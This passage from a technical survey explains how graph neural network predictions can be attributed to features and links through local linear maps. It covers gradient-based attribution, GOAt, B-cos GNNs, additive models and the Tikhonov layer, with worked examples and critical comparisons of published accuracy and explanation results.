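Σᵥ Σₕ Sᵢᵥ Sᵥⱼ (W₀)ₖₕ Gᵥₕ (W₁)ₕc.

Each term corresponds to one path from node j to node i through hidden unit h at a middle node v. A gate of 0 removes all the paths through that unit at that node. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) builds the local model of an ordinary ReLU network in the same way, by multiplying the active weights along the paths from input to output.

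If every gate were 1, the sum would factor into (S²)ᵢⱼ Θₖc, as in SGC, where every word in a cited paper has the same share. Gates that differ between nodes prevent this factoring, so one word can count for more in a cited paper than in the paper itself, while another counts for less.

In the four-node network, node 1's logit depends on the gates at nodes 1, 2 and 4. The second hidden unit is on at all three nodes, while the first is on only at node 1, where its −f2 cancels the second unit's f2. The hidden units therefore sum to f1 at node 1 and f2 at nodes 2 and 4, and the logit is (2 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3. Writing these averages in terms of the original features gives the linear map.

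| Node | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/9 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.67 | 2.33 |

Feature 2 contributes 2.33 to the logit of 3, and 2.00 of that comes from node 3. Removing the activations had given all the credit to feature 1. The linear surrogate also ranked feature 2 first, but the surrogate's contributions added up to 3.08 rather than 3.

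### Gradient times input

A small enough change in X leaves every gate unchanged, so each weight in the map is the derivative of a logit with respect to one feature value. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) states the general result for ReLU networks, that each row of the map is the gradient of one output. Backpropagation therefore gives all the weights with one backward pass per logit. Multiplying each weight by its feature value, a method known as gradient times input, gives the contributions.

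The gradient must be of the logit, not the probability, because softmax is not piecewise linear. If the competing class has a logit of zero, node 1's probability is 0.95, but applying gradient times input to the probability gives contributions that sum to only 0.14.

A feature can have a large weight but contribute nothing because its value is 0, as with feature 2 at node 1, whose weight is 2/9. In a text classifier, a word that appears nowhere in the neighbourhood contributes zero, even if adding it would change the prediction. When a prediction may depend on a missing word, it helps to look at the weights as well as the contributions.

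Several other attribution methods are variations on this calculation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that two of them, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, are equivalent to backpropagation with the gradient modified at the nonlinear steps.

### Where biases enter

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every feature doubles the output without switching any ReLU on or off. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use this property in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* to prove that the feature contributions sum exactly to the output. If the network has biases, the output also includes a constant, which is the sum of each bias times the output's gradient with respect to it.

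This constant changes from input to input because a hidden unit's bias counts only at nodes where the unit is on. If the first hidden unit in the four-node network had a bias of 0.3, none of the gates would change. The unit would still be on only at node 1, so the bias would add 0.3/3 = 0.1 to node 1's logit. With the ReLUs removed, it would add 0.3.

Sometimes the constant is the entire output. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x contributes nothing and the constant is 1. This correctly describes the function near x = 2 but doesn't show that the output would be 0 if x were 0.

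It is better to report the constant on its own line than to spread it over the features. Spreading it would make the scores add up to the logit but lose information, because a linear model with D features has D + 1 numbers and D scores can't represent them all. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, scores for the features alone can't both account for the whole output and stay the same throughout a region where the network is linear. If the constant makes up most of the logit, the feature contributions explain little of the prediction.

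Batch normalisation also adds to the constant. After training, it subtracts a stored mean from each hidden unit, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are all fixed, so the step is linear plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit biases this creates are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

### Exact at a point, wrong over a range

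The map stops being valid once a gate switches. We can see this in the four-node network by changing only feature 1 at node 1, which starts at 6.

| Feature 1 at node 1 | Nodes among 1, 2 and 4 where the first unit is on | Slope of node 1's logit | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | None | 0 | 2.67 |
| 3 to 9 | 1 | 1/9 | 2.33 |
| 9 to 12 | 1, 4 | 2/9 | 1.33 |
| Above 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 3/9 | 0 |

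The slope is 1/9 up to 9, then 2/9 up to 12, and 3/9 beyond that. Above 12, every gate that affects node 1 is on, so the slope is the same as when the activations are removed, and feature 2 contributes nothing even though its values never changed. At a value of 15, the map extracted at the original input gives a logit of 4, but the network's logit is 5.

For the same reason, a feature's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the logit by 0.33, although its contribution is 0.67, because the first unit at node 1 switches off halfway. Setting feature 2 to zero at every node lowers the logit by 1.00, although its contribution is 2.33, because the first unit switches on at nodes 2 and 4. Both measures still rank feature 2 above feature 1 in this example.

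The map is valid in a given direction until the first hidden unit switches. The distance to each unit's switch is its input's distance from zero divided by the rate at which that input approaches zero. At node 4, the first unit's input is −1 and rises by 1/3 for each increase of 1 in feature 1 at node 1, so the unit switches when the feature has risen by 3, to 9. In a network with several layers, this calculation has to use the local map at each layer.

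On Cora, adding or removing even one word may take the input outside this range. Rerunning the network with that change is then safer than relying on the slope. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that gradients also become noisy and less reliable in deep networks.

*GRAFT* uses integrated gradients, which is meant to avoid relying on the gradient at a single point. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. In a ReLU network without biases, however, the average from a baseline of zero equals the gradient at the input, because scaling all the features together does not switch any gates. In the four-node network, the method again gives 0.67 and 2.33.

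In a network with biases, the average slope used by integrated gradients can differ from the local slope. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this can reverse the ranking of features between two points in the same linear region. For example, the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3ReLU(x₁ − 1) has slopes of 4 and 2 at both (4, 4) and (1.2, 1.2). Integrated gradients from zero gives scores of 13 and 8 at the first point, but 1.8 and 2.4 at the second. Unlike the slopes, these scores add up to the whole change in output from the baseline.

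One usually approximates the average from a few dozen points on the line. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses a polynomial network, for which a limited number of points gives the exact average.

### Pooling, normalisation and attention

Summing or averaging the nodes to classify a whole graph keeps the map exact, since both operations are linear. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each hidden unit over the nodes, acts as another gate. For each hidden unit, the map selects the node with the largest value, and it stays valid until a different node has the largest value.

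Layer normalisation is harder to handle because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. Doubling the input to this step doubles the standard deviation, so the output barely changes. Gradient times input then gives contributions that sum to almost zero, whatever the output is. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the fraction of the total contribution that passes back through this step is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, that fraction is about 0.001%.

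Attention weights, too, depend on the current input. Suppose a node combines two values, a = 1 and b = 0, with softmax weights based on the values themselves. The weight on a is 0.73, so the output is 0.73. There are two ways to compute a's contribution:

- Holding the attention weights fixed gives 0.73, which matches the output.
- Differentiating through them gives 0.93, because raising a also increases its weight.

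The first figure accounts for the output under the attention weights the network used, so holding attention fixed is suitable for dividing up a logit. The second is the correct slope for a small change in a, so differentiating through attention is suitable for predicting the effect of such a change, but contributions calculated this way don't generally add up to the output. A feature that gets a much larger score in the second calculation acts partly by redirecting attention.

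Ali and colleagues recommend fixing both the attention weights and the normalising factor, which takes only a small change to the code. They tested this on a graph transformer, a GNN built from attention layers. The test ranked nodes rather than individual features, adding them to an empty graph in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On BACE, a set of 1,522 molecules, their method scored 0.707, against 0.646 for ordinary gradient times input and 0.624 for a random order. Fixing only the normalising factor gave 0.702 and fixing only the attention weights gave 0.645, so nearly all the gain came from fixing the normalising factor. On images of digits converted to graphs, the gain was much smaller, from 0.942 to 0.948.

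Fixing these terms also narrows the range over which the map is valid. A ReLU network's map is valid throughout a region, however small, whereas a map with frozen attention is generally exact only at a single point. Golden (2025) applied the same approach to language models in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezing the attention, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of each activation. The resulting map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but failed for nearby inputs. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output even at the original input.

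### GOAt: dividing the output among its factors

So far we have held the links fixed and given credit only to the features. Links are harder to score because S enters at every layer, so the logit contains products of links. Schnake and colleagues therefore give credit to walks, which are sequences of links from an input node to the node being classified. Four walks account for node 1's logit in the four-node network. The walks 3→2→1 and 3→4→1 contribute 1.00 each, 1→1→1 contributes 0.67 and 2→2→1 contributes 0.33. Node 3 therefore matters, and its influence arrives equally through both of its neighbours.

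Graph Output Attribution (GOAt; Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) splits the credit further. It writes the output as a sum of products, each containing a feature value, some links, some gates and fixed weights, and divides every product equally among its variable factors. If one product is 10 × A₁₁ × A₁₂ × A₂₃ and all three links are present, each link receives 10/3, since removing any one would reduce the product to zero. A link's score is the sum of its shares from all the products that contain it.

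For features, the equal split adds little to gradient times input. In a two-layer GCN, a product without biases has four variable factors (two entries of S, a gate and a feature value), so the feature receives a quarter of each product. Its direct score is therefore a quarter of its contribution in the local map. In the four-node network, the scores are 0.17 and 0.58, in the same proportion as the contributions of 0.67 and 2.33.

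Gates are not inputs, so GOAt then has to pass their credit on. It divides each gate's credit equally among the nonzero features of the gate's node and the links close enough to affect the gate. Lu and colleagues describe this step as approximate, and it is quite rough in the four-node network. The second hidden unit at node 2 receives an input of 4, of which 3 comes from node 3 and 1 from node 2 itself. Node 2's feature gets a share of the credit for that unit's gate, but node 3's feature gets none.

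The equal split also assumes that each factor can be present or absent without affecting the others. Lu and colleagues justify this for graphs with many nodes, where a single input has little influence on any gate. The assumption fails in the four-node network, where setting feature 1 to zero at node 1 switches off a gate in the same product. Lu and colleagues report that GOAt works on small graphs too, but that result is about its performance, not whether the assumption holds.

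GOAt treats biases more carefully than plain gradient times input. Some units may be on even when all the features and links are zero, so GOAt subtracts the credit that their gates would receive in that case. Lu and colleagues state that the final scores add up to the difference between the output with the inputs and the output without them.

The GOAt experiments held the features constant and assigned all the credit to links. On a GCN, removing the links that GOAt ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing those chosen by competing explainers, at every level of sparsity tested. GOAt took 0.83 seconds per molecule on NCI1, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and 542 for SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs. But the comparison did not include the plain gradient, so it doesn't show how much the equal split improves on it. Someone must also derive GOAt's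 expansion for each architecture, whereas backpropagation is automatic.

### What edge gradients reveal about other explainers

An edge gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the weight of a link. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular explainers are closely related to edge gradients. Most of its proofs concern networks that sum over neighbours, have no biases and classify nodes into two classes. The analysis covers links and does not rank features.

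Their main result is that the best GNNExplainer mask value for a link, considered alone, is 1 if the link's gradient stays positive as its weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient stays negative. GNNExplainer therefore tends to record only the sign of the gradient, and loses the difference between a link that matters a lot and one that matters slightly. It also gives a link that counts against the prediction the same score as an irrelevant one.

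In a test on an artificial graph, a one-layer linear network predicted whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with a rule that keeps links with positive gradients. The similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer ReLU network that predicted the distance to the nearest infected node.

He, Mishne and colleagues tested the condition about signs by training GCNs, graph attention networks and GINs with one to five layers, then varying the link weights between 0 and 1. Only a small percentage of the gradients changed sign in node classification, with slightly more changes in more nonlinear networks, but almost all of them changed sign in graph classification. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled those given by the sign rule on many of those networks, which may be because its penalty on large masks leads it to discard links whose gradients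 are negative at full weight.

In a linear network, the gradient for a link in one layer equals how much the output falls when that link is removed from that layer only. This does not extend to removing the link from the whole graph, because the logit can contain products of the link's values in different layers. In a GCN, removing a link also changes the other entries of S at the two nodes it joined.

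To extend the analysis to ReLU networks, He, Mishne and colleagues assume that every unit is on independently with the same probability. The network's expected output is then a scaled-down copy of its output without the ReLUs. This is a strong assumption, because the features determine which units are on in a trained network. In the four-node network, the second unit is on at every node and the first at only one. Removing the ReLUs also changed the order of the nodes' logits, which scaling alone can't do. Even so, edge gradients and deletion within single layers gave very similar scores on the four-layer ReLU network.

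The same paper connects GOAt to gradients without assuming linearity. Before the adjustments for gates and biases, a GOAt score is a sum of gradient-times-input scores for walks through individual hidden units, with each score divided by the number of factors in its product. Practitioners can therefore compute this part of GOAt by backpropagation, without deriving the expansion by hand.

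## Training a network whose linear map can be read

A ReLU network's local map reproduces each output exactly, but training does not push the map's weights towards patterns that a person could recognise. Some researchers have therefore changed the network so that training produces a readable map. The design closest to a linear model is the B-cos GNN, which computes every prediction by multiplying the features by an input-dependent matrix.

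### The B-cos transform

A hidden unit normally computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed this formula for image classifiers. They rescale the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and raise the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ |cos θ|^B sign(cos θ).

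With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit whose weights have length 1. A larger B weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. At an angle of 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the output is half of ‖x‖ for B = 1, a quarter for B = 2 and an eighth for B = 3. An input that points in the same direction as the weights gives an output of ‖x‖ for any B, which is the maximum for an input of that length.

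A B above 1 makes the unit nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. The unit is still a weighted sum of its inputs, because ‖x‖ cos θ is just ŵ · x:

B-cos(x; w) = |cos θ|^(B−1) ŵ · x.

The effective weights are ŵ times a factor between 0 and 1. A ReLU gate has to be 0 or 1, but this factor varies smoothly with the angle. For a whole layer, the effective matrix is

W̃(x) = diag(|cos(x, Ŵ)|^(B−1)) Ŵ,

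where each row of Ŵ holds one unit's rescaled weights and the diagonal matrix holds one factor per unit. Stacking layers multiplies these matrices together. The layers have no biases, so there is no constant to report.

### Why summing over neighbours preserves the map

Groß and colleagues put these layers into a GIN, keeping its sum over neighbours but replacing its MLP with a stack of B-cos layers.

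Their proof that the network stays linear in this sense goes layer by layer. Let x be the features of all the nodes in one long list, and suppose that each node's representation is some input-dependent matrix times x, so hⱼ = Wⱼx. The sum over node i and its neighbours is then

hᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ = (Wᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ) x,

which has the same form. The B-cos layers multiply it by one more input-dependent matrix. The input features have this form to begin with, so every later representation has it too, and so does the sum over nodes in graph classification. The prediction is therefore W(X, A)x, and feature k at node j contributes its weight times its value.

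The proof allows any fixed weights in the sum, so averaging with S would also preserve the form. Groß and colleagues tested only plain sums and left averages and attention to future work. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined B-cos explanations with attention and normalisation layers in image models, so attention may also be feasible on graphs.

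For molecules, the network adds a vector e representing the bond type to each neighbour's representation h before summing. A layer that receives h + e outputs W̃h + W̃e, and the W̃e term doesn't come from any node feature. The feature contributions therefore may not add up to the logit, and the remainder should be listed separately, like the constant in a network with biases.

We can show the arithmetic on the ring by replacing the two ReLU units with B-cos units that point in the same directions, (1, −1)/√2 and (0, 1), setting B = 2 and keeping the averaging. Node 1's logit depends on the hidden sums at nodes 1, 2 and 4.

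| Node | Averaged features (f1, f2) | Factor, unit 1 | Factor, unit 2 | Effective weights on (f1, f2) | Hidden sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.32 | 0.45 | (0.22, 0.22) | 0.67 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 0.32 | 0.89 | (0.22, 0.67) | 3.13 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | 0.20 | 0.83 | (0.14, 0.69) | 2.36 |

The logit, which is the average of the three sums, is 2.05. Feature 1 contributes 0.39 and feature 2 contributes 1.66. The ReLU network's local map also ranked feature 2 first, but the function here is different and uses reused weights, so the agreement is weak evidence about either network.

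### Are the weights more meaningful than a ReLU network's?

A ReLU network without biases also splits its output exactly into weights times values. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos layers differ in the weights that training produces, and their reasoning goes back to Böhle and colleagues. A B-cos unit reaches its maximum output only if its weights point in the direction of its input, and the network reaches its maximum only if every unit does. The image networks train with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a higher logit for the correct class always lowers the loss. Training can raise that logit in a ReLU network by making the weights longer, but this doesn't work in a B-cos network, so training has to turn the weights towards patterns typical of the class.

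Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of B with a single unit that separates one cluster of points from another. With B = 1, the best weights change when the other cluster moves, because they describe the boundary between the two. With a high B, the best weights point towards the first cluster wherever the other one is.

Weights that point at a class are not always what the reader of an explanation wants, because a feature can make a large contribution by being typical of the class without being evidence for that class over another. Suppose every member of one class has the features (1, 1) and every member of the other has (1, −1), so feature 1 doesn't help tell them apart. Under the same loss, and with no added constant, the best weights for B = 1 or B = 2 are (0, 1), which ignore feature 1. For B = 3, one of the best solutions is (1, 1)/√2, and half of the first class's logit then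 comes from the feature that both classes share.

The B-cos map's effective weights also differ from the slopes of the output, unlike those of a ReLU network's local map. At node 1 of the ring, the second B-cos unit has weights (0, 1), input (2, 1) and output 0.45. The first averaged feature has zero weight and so contributes nothing, but deleting it aligns the input with the weights and raises the output to 1. For the second averaged feature, the effective weight is 0.45 but the slope is 0.80. To get the B-cos map by backpropagation, one has to hold the cosine factors fixed, much as one freezes attention weights. The map divides the output exactly among the features, but it can be a poor guide to how the output changes when a feature changes.

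A feature with a value of zero also cannot contribute to the prediction. For images, Böhle and colleagues add an inverted copy of each colour channel so that dark pixels can contribute. Groß and colleagues do the same with brightness in one of their datasets. On Cora, letting a word's absence contribute would require a second column for every word, bringing the total to 2,866 features.

The best evidence for the alignment argument comes from images. Böhle and colleagues built networks in which each unit outputs the larger of two B-cos values, so with B = 1 the network is piecewise linear, much like a ReLU network. They arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to each class came from the image of that class. This share rose markedly with B. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B =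 1.25 and fell to 92.4% at B = 2.5. All of these networks have an exact linear map, so exactness can't explain why the share rose.

### Accuracy on six graph datasets

Groß and colleagues compared B-cos GINs with ReLU GINs of the same depth and width, training each five times from different random seeds. They set B to 2 throughout. They also retrained GSAT, a GNN that learns attention weights on the links, with a penalty for passing on too much information. The table gives the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

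| Dataset | Task | Ordinary GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | Which of two motifs a graph contains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | Type and position of two halogen atoms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp | Handwritten digits as graphs of image patches | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN | Which nodes belong to a planted pattern | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | Activity of compounds against lung cancer | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
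| MolHIV | Whether molecules inhibit HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The B-cos network lost eight points on NCI1 and six on MolHIV, the two datasets of real molecules. The standard deviations are between one and three points, so seed-to-seed variation is unlikely to explain the losses. GSAT lost only two points on NCI1, although Groß and colleagues describe it and B-cos as trailing by similar margins on both datasets. They couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy, so GSAT may be better than these figures suggest.

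The size of the gain on MNIST-75sp is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent F1 scores for the ordinary GIN. The table of explanation results lists 0.89 or 0.90, depending on the row, instead of 0.86. The B-cos network's advantage is therefore between three and seven points.

### Overlap with known rationales

Three of the datasets come with a rationale, a set of nodes that is supposed to determine the label. Groß and colleagues summed each node's contributions over its features and took as many top-ranked nodes as the rationale contains. They then computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. Finding four nodes of a five-node motif gives 4/6, or 0.67. For comparison, they applied GNNExplainer and integrated gradients to the ordinary GIN.

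| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 61 to 78 for integrated gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer.

Di-Halo-Benzene is the most convincing of the three benchmarks. Groß and colleagues built it by attaching a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to molecular scaffolds. There are nine classes, one for each combination of three halogens and three relative positions. A network has to use both the atom types and the links, because the atom types identify only the halogen and the links only the position. The rationale is the ring's six carbon atoms and the two halogens.

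On MNIST-75sp, by contrast, the rationale is every image patch that isn't black, so ranking the patches by brightness would give a perfect score without any network. The motif graphs that Pereira and colleagues solved using the links alone share this weakness.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that high overlap is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. They also summed over features before scoring, so none of these results shows how well a B-cos map ranks individual features.

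The comparison also changes the network and the explanation method together, since it compares integrated gradients on a ReLU network with B-cos contributions on a B-cos network. Gradient times input on the ReLU network would have been a closer match, because it is the ReLU counterpart of a B-cos contribution.

### What changes as B rises

Varying B within the same architecture tests the trade-off more directly. Groß and colleagues trained B-cos GINs with B from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5. At B = 1 the update functions are effectively linear, and the network did poorly on three of the four datasets. Raising B to 2 increased F1 on NCI1 from 0.581 to 0.703, and ROC-AUC on MolHIV from 0.752 to 0.791. The low F1 on NCI1 at B = 1 is consistent with Chen, Bian and Sun's result that a fully linear model scored 15 points lower than a GCN on that dataset.

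Some nonlinearity therefore helps a lot on NCI1. On these figures, B-cos layers close a little over half of the gap between the linear network and the ordinary GIN's 0.80, although the sweep used validation data and the 0.80 comes from test data.

Beyond B = 2, accuracy on the real datasets fell slightly, while explanations on the synthetic datasets kept improving. The explanation score, which is the ROC-AUC for distinguishing rationale nodes from other nodes by their contributions, rose to about 95% at B = 2 and approached 100% at B = 3.

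The improvement up to B = 2 could come from stronger alignment or from higher accuracy, since a network that hasn't learned the task can hardly highlight the right nodes. The improvement beyond B = 2 probably comes from stronger alignment, because the networks already classified the synthetic test graphs perfectly at B = 2. If a network is equally accurate on validation data at several values of B, a user could reasonably choose the highest of them.

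### One curve per feature

B-cos layers let features interact, which is why the weights change from input to input. Additive models forbid interactions between features, and in return each feature has a fixed effect that one can plot. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, introduced GNAN, which learns a curve fₖ for each feature and one curve ρ for distance. Each curve is a small neural network with a single number as its input. The logit of node i is

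Σₖ Σⱼ ρ(1/(1+ℓᵢⱼ)) fₖ(xⱼₖ) / nᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between nodes i and j, and nᵢⱼ is the number of nodes at that distance from i. On the ring, node 1's own transformed features get the weight ρ(1), the average over nodes 2 and 4 gets ρ(1/2), and node 3 gets ρ(1/3).

Each term belongs to one feature at one node, so the contributions add up exactly, as in SGC. Unlike in SGC, doubling a feature's value need not double its contribution. GNAN could not reproduce the unit ReLU(f1 − f2) from the four-node network, because the effect of one feature in that unit depends on the other.

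Every part of a GNAN can be inspected, but there can be many parts. With several classes, each feature has one curve per class, which makes 10,031 curves on Cora, as many as SGC has weights. The model is much smaller on Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The features there record only the atom type, so each curve reduces to a single number, and the whole model consists of the distance curve, 14 numbers and a constant of −5.67.

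Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude from these numbers that calcium, sodium and lithium make the model more likely to predict a mutagen, and that nitrogen and phosphorus make it slightly less likely. But the formula adds the constant once for every atom, and each atom has exactly one type, so an atom's full effect depends on its type's number plus the constant. The numbers can be used to compare atom types, but a positive number doesn't guarantee that adding such an atom would raise the logit.

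*Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features* (Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, 2025) proposed a smaller additive model, G-NAMRFF. It mixes each feature over the graph with the same filter, Σₕ αₕL^h, then applies a separate curve to each filtered feature and adds up the results. Each curve is a weighted sum of cosines with random, fixed frequencies, so only the weights need training. For 100 features, G-NAMRFF has about 10,000 learned parameters, compared with about 1.7 million for a GNAN of typical size.

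Filtering before applying the curves makes the model harder to interpret. A feature's total contribution to a node is exact, but that total cannot be divided exactly among the neighbours because the curve is nonlinear. Reddy and colleagues also plot the curves against raw feature values, although the model applies them to filtered ones.

The filter coefficients are easy to misread too. Powers of L mix several distances, as they do in ChebyNet, so the size of αₕ does not measure the importance of the neighbours h links away, although Reddy and colleagues treat it that way. For example, if α₀ = 1 and α₁ = −1, the filter is I − L, which averages over the neighbours and ignores the node's own features, even though the two coefficients are the same size.

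### The accuracy of the additive models

Both papers claim that interpretability comes with little loss of accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent, which are comparable only within a paper because the set-ups differ.

| Dataset | GNAN (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) | Best other GNN (same paper) | GNAN (Reddy and colleagues) | G-NAMRFF (same paper) | Best other GNN (same paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
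| Cora | 81.1 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| CiteSeer | 75.8 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| PubMed | 86.9 | 88.4 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Cornell | 85.7 | 86.0 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Proteins | 73.2 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 72.2 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 71.7 | 75.7 |
| NCI1 | 76.9 | 80.5 | 50.9 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| PTC | 64.9 | 67.1 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 57.1 |

GNAN can be plotted in full and still performs close to the best competitor on these datasets. In its own paper, it trails by at most 3.6 points, and it has the highest score on Tolokers and the lowest error on three tasks that involve predicting molecular properties.

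G-NAMRFF loses more accuracy. At least one GNN scored higher on each of the six node classification datasets, although Reddy and colleagues write that G-NAMRFF matches or exceeds other GNNs on all of them. The gap ranges from 1.4 points on Cora to 7.3 on a large graph of products. In graph classification, G-NAMRFF did better than the other GNNs on PTC and MUTAG and worse on the remaining three datasets.

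Its lead over GNAN is also doubtful. NCI1 has about as many active compounds as inactive ones, so the 50.9% that Reddy and colleagues report for GNAN is no better than guessing. On Cornell, their scores for four other networks are identical to those in GNAN's own paper, but their score for GNAN is 14 points lower than the one in that paper. GNAN was probably poorly tuned in these comparisons.

The two models also differ in which features matter, even when trained on the same dataset. On Mutagenicity, nitrogen slightly lowers the prediction in GNAN, but in G-NAMRFF it is among the atoms with the largest positive contributions. Part of this difference may come from GNAN's constant, and part from G-NAMRFF's totals, which sum over all the atoms of a type. The difference on PubMed, a dataset of papers about type 1, type 2 or gestational diabetes, is harder to explain. In GNAN, the word "children"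 counts against type 1 and in favour of gestational diabetes, while in G-NAMRFF it counts most strongly for type 1. Reddy and colleagues point out that their G-NAMRFF result fits clinical knowledge, since type 1 diabetes often affects children. That makes the curve plausible, but both curves accurately describe their own models. A curve from one additive model is therefore weak evidence about the data until other models with similar accuracy show the same effect.

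### The Tikhonov layer

Some designs make the mixing over the graph readable and leave the treatment of features opaque. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, replace repeated averaging with a single matrix,

R = (p(L) + Q)⁻¹Q,

where p is a learned polynomial and Q is a diagonal matrix with a positive score qᵢ for each node. For a feature column x, the output z = Rx is the list of values that minimises

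Σᵢ qᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + zᵀp(L)z.

The sum penalises moving a node away from its original value, and the last term penalises patterns for which p is high. The layer makes the values of linked nodes more similar if p increases with frequency, and favours differences between them if p decreases.

A node with a large score qᵢ keeps its own features, and one with a small score takes its value mostly from the graph. For example, the first feature on the ring is (6, 0, 0, 0). We use p(λ) = λ/2, which is close to what the layer learned in several experiments. With a score of 10 at every node, the output is about (5.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1), almost the original values. If only node 1 keeps its score of 10 and the others drop to 0.1, the output is about (5.9, 3.8, 3.1, 3.8), because the other nodes now take their values from node 1.

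The scores and the polynomial can be read, but not the steps before and after them. The Q-network, a separate GNN of any depth, computes the scores from the graph and its features. After the layer, the network mixes the features with a weight matrix, applies an activation and pools the result, which an MLP turns into a prediction. R acts on every feature column in the same way, so the scores show where in the graph the network relies on a node's own features but not which features it relies on.

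Tremblay and colleagues prove that, for a fixed p, different scores always give a different R. The explanation is therefore part of the computation, but the proof doesn't rule out an MLP that gives the same output despite the difference. They also acknowledge that the Q-network could learn shortcuts or encode the label in the scores. In their triangle-detection task, every node has the same feature, and the nodes of a triangle receive noticeably higher scores than the rest. The Q-network must already have picked out the triangle to assign these scores, but the scores don't show how it did so.

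In another test, the graphs carried a signal in their features, their links or both. The median score was high when the signal was in the features and fell smoothly as more of it moved to the links, as it should under the intended interpretation of the score. Other tasks could be solved in more than one way. When the task was to count green nodes, one trained network gave the green nodes higher scores, while others gave high scores everywhere, with no clear relation to colour. Both solutions work because the task doesn't require the graph.

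The reported tasks are all synthetic, so how much accuracy the layer would lose on real data is unknown. The layer did about as well as the alternatives on these tasks. It averaged 95% on the triangle task, against 94% for the best graph attention network and 100% for a transformer. The 99.4% that Tremblay and colleagues emphasise comes from the best of five runs. The layer's average error in predicting a graph's diameter was 1.20, compared with about 1.6 for the best deep GNN and 1.05 for the best transformer. Different settings lowered the error to 1.12 and produced a different pattern of scores.

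## Turning weights into a ranking of features

Sorting features by the size of their weights is a poor way to rank them, because the order can depend on the features' units, on the class chosen for comparison and on whether a feature has near-copies. To produce a defensible ranking, one standardises the averaged features, decides which classes to compare, computes weights or contributions, combines them over nodes, and checks how much the order changes when the data change.

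### Units and standardisation

In the surrogate for the four-node network, feature 1 had a weight of 0.29 and feature 2 had a weight of 0.93. If feature 2 were a length in centimetres, recording it in millimetres would multiply its values by 10 and divide its weight by 10, to 0.093. Feature 1 would then have the larger weight, although every prediction would stay the same.

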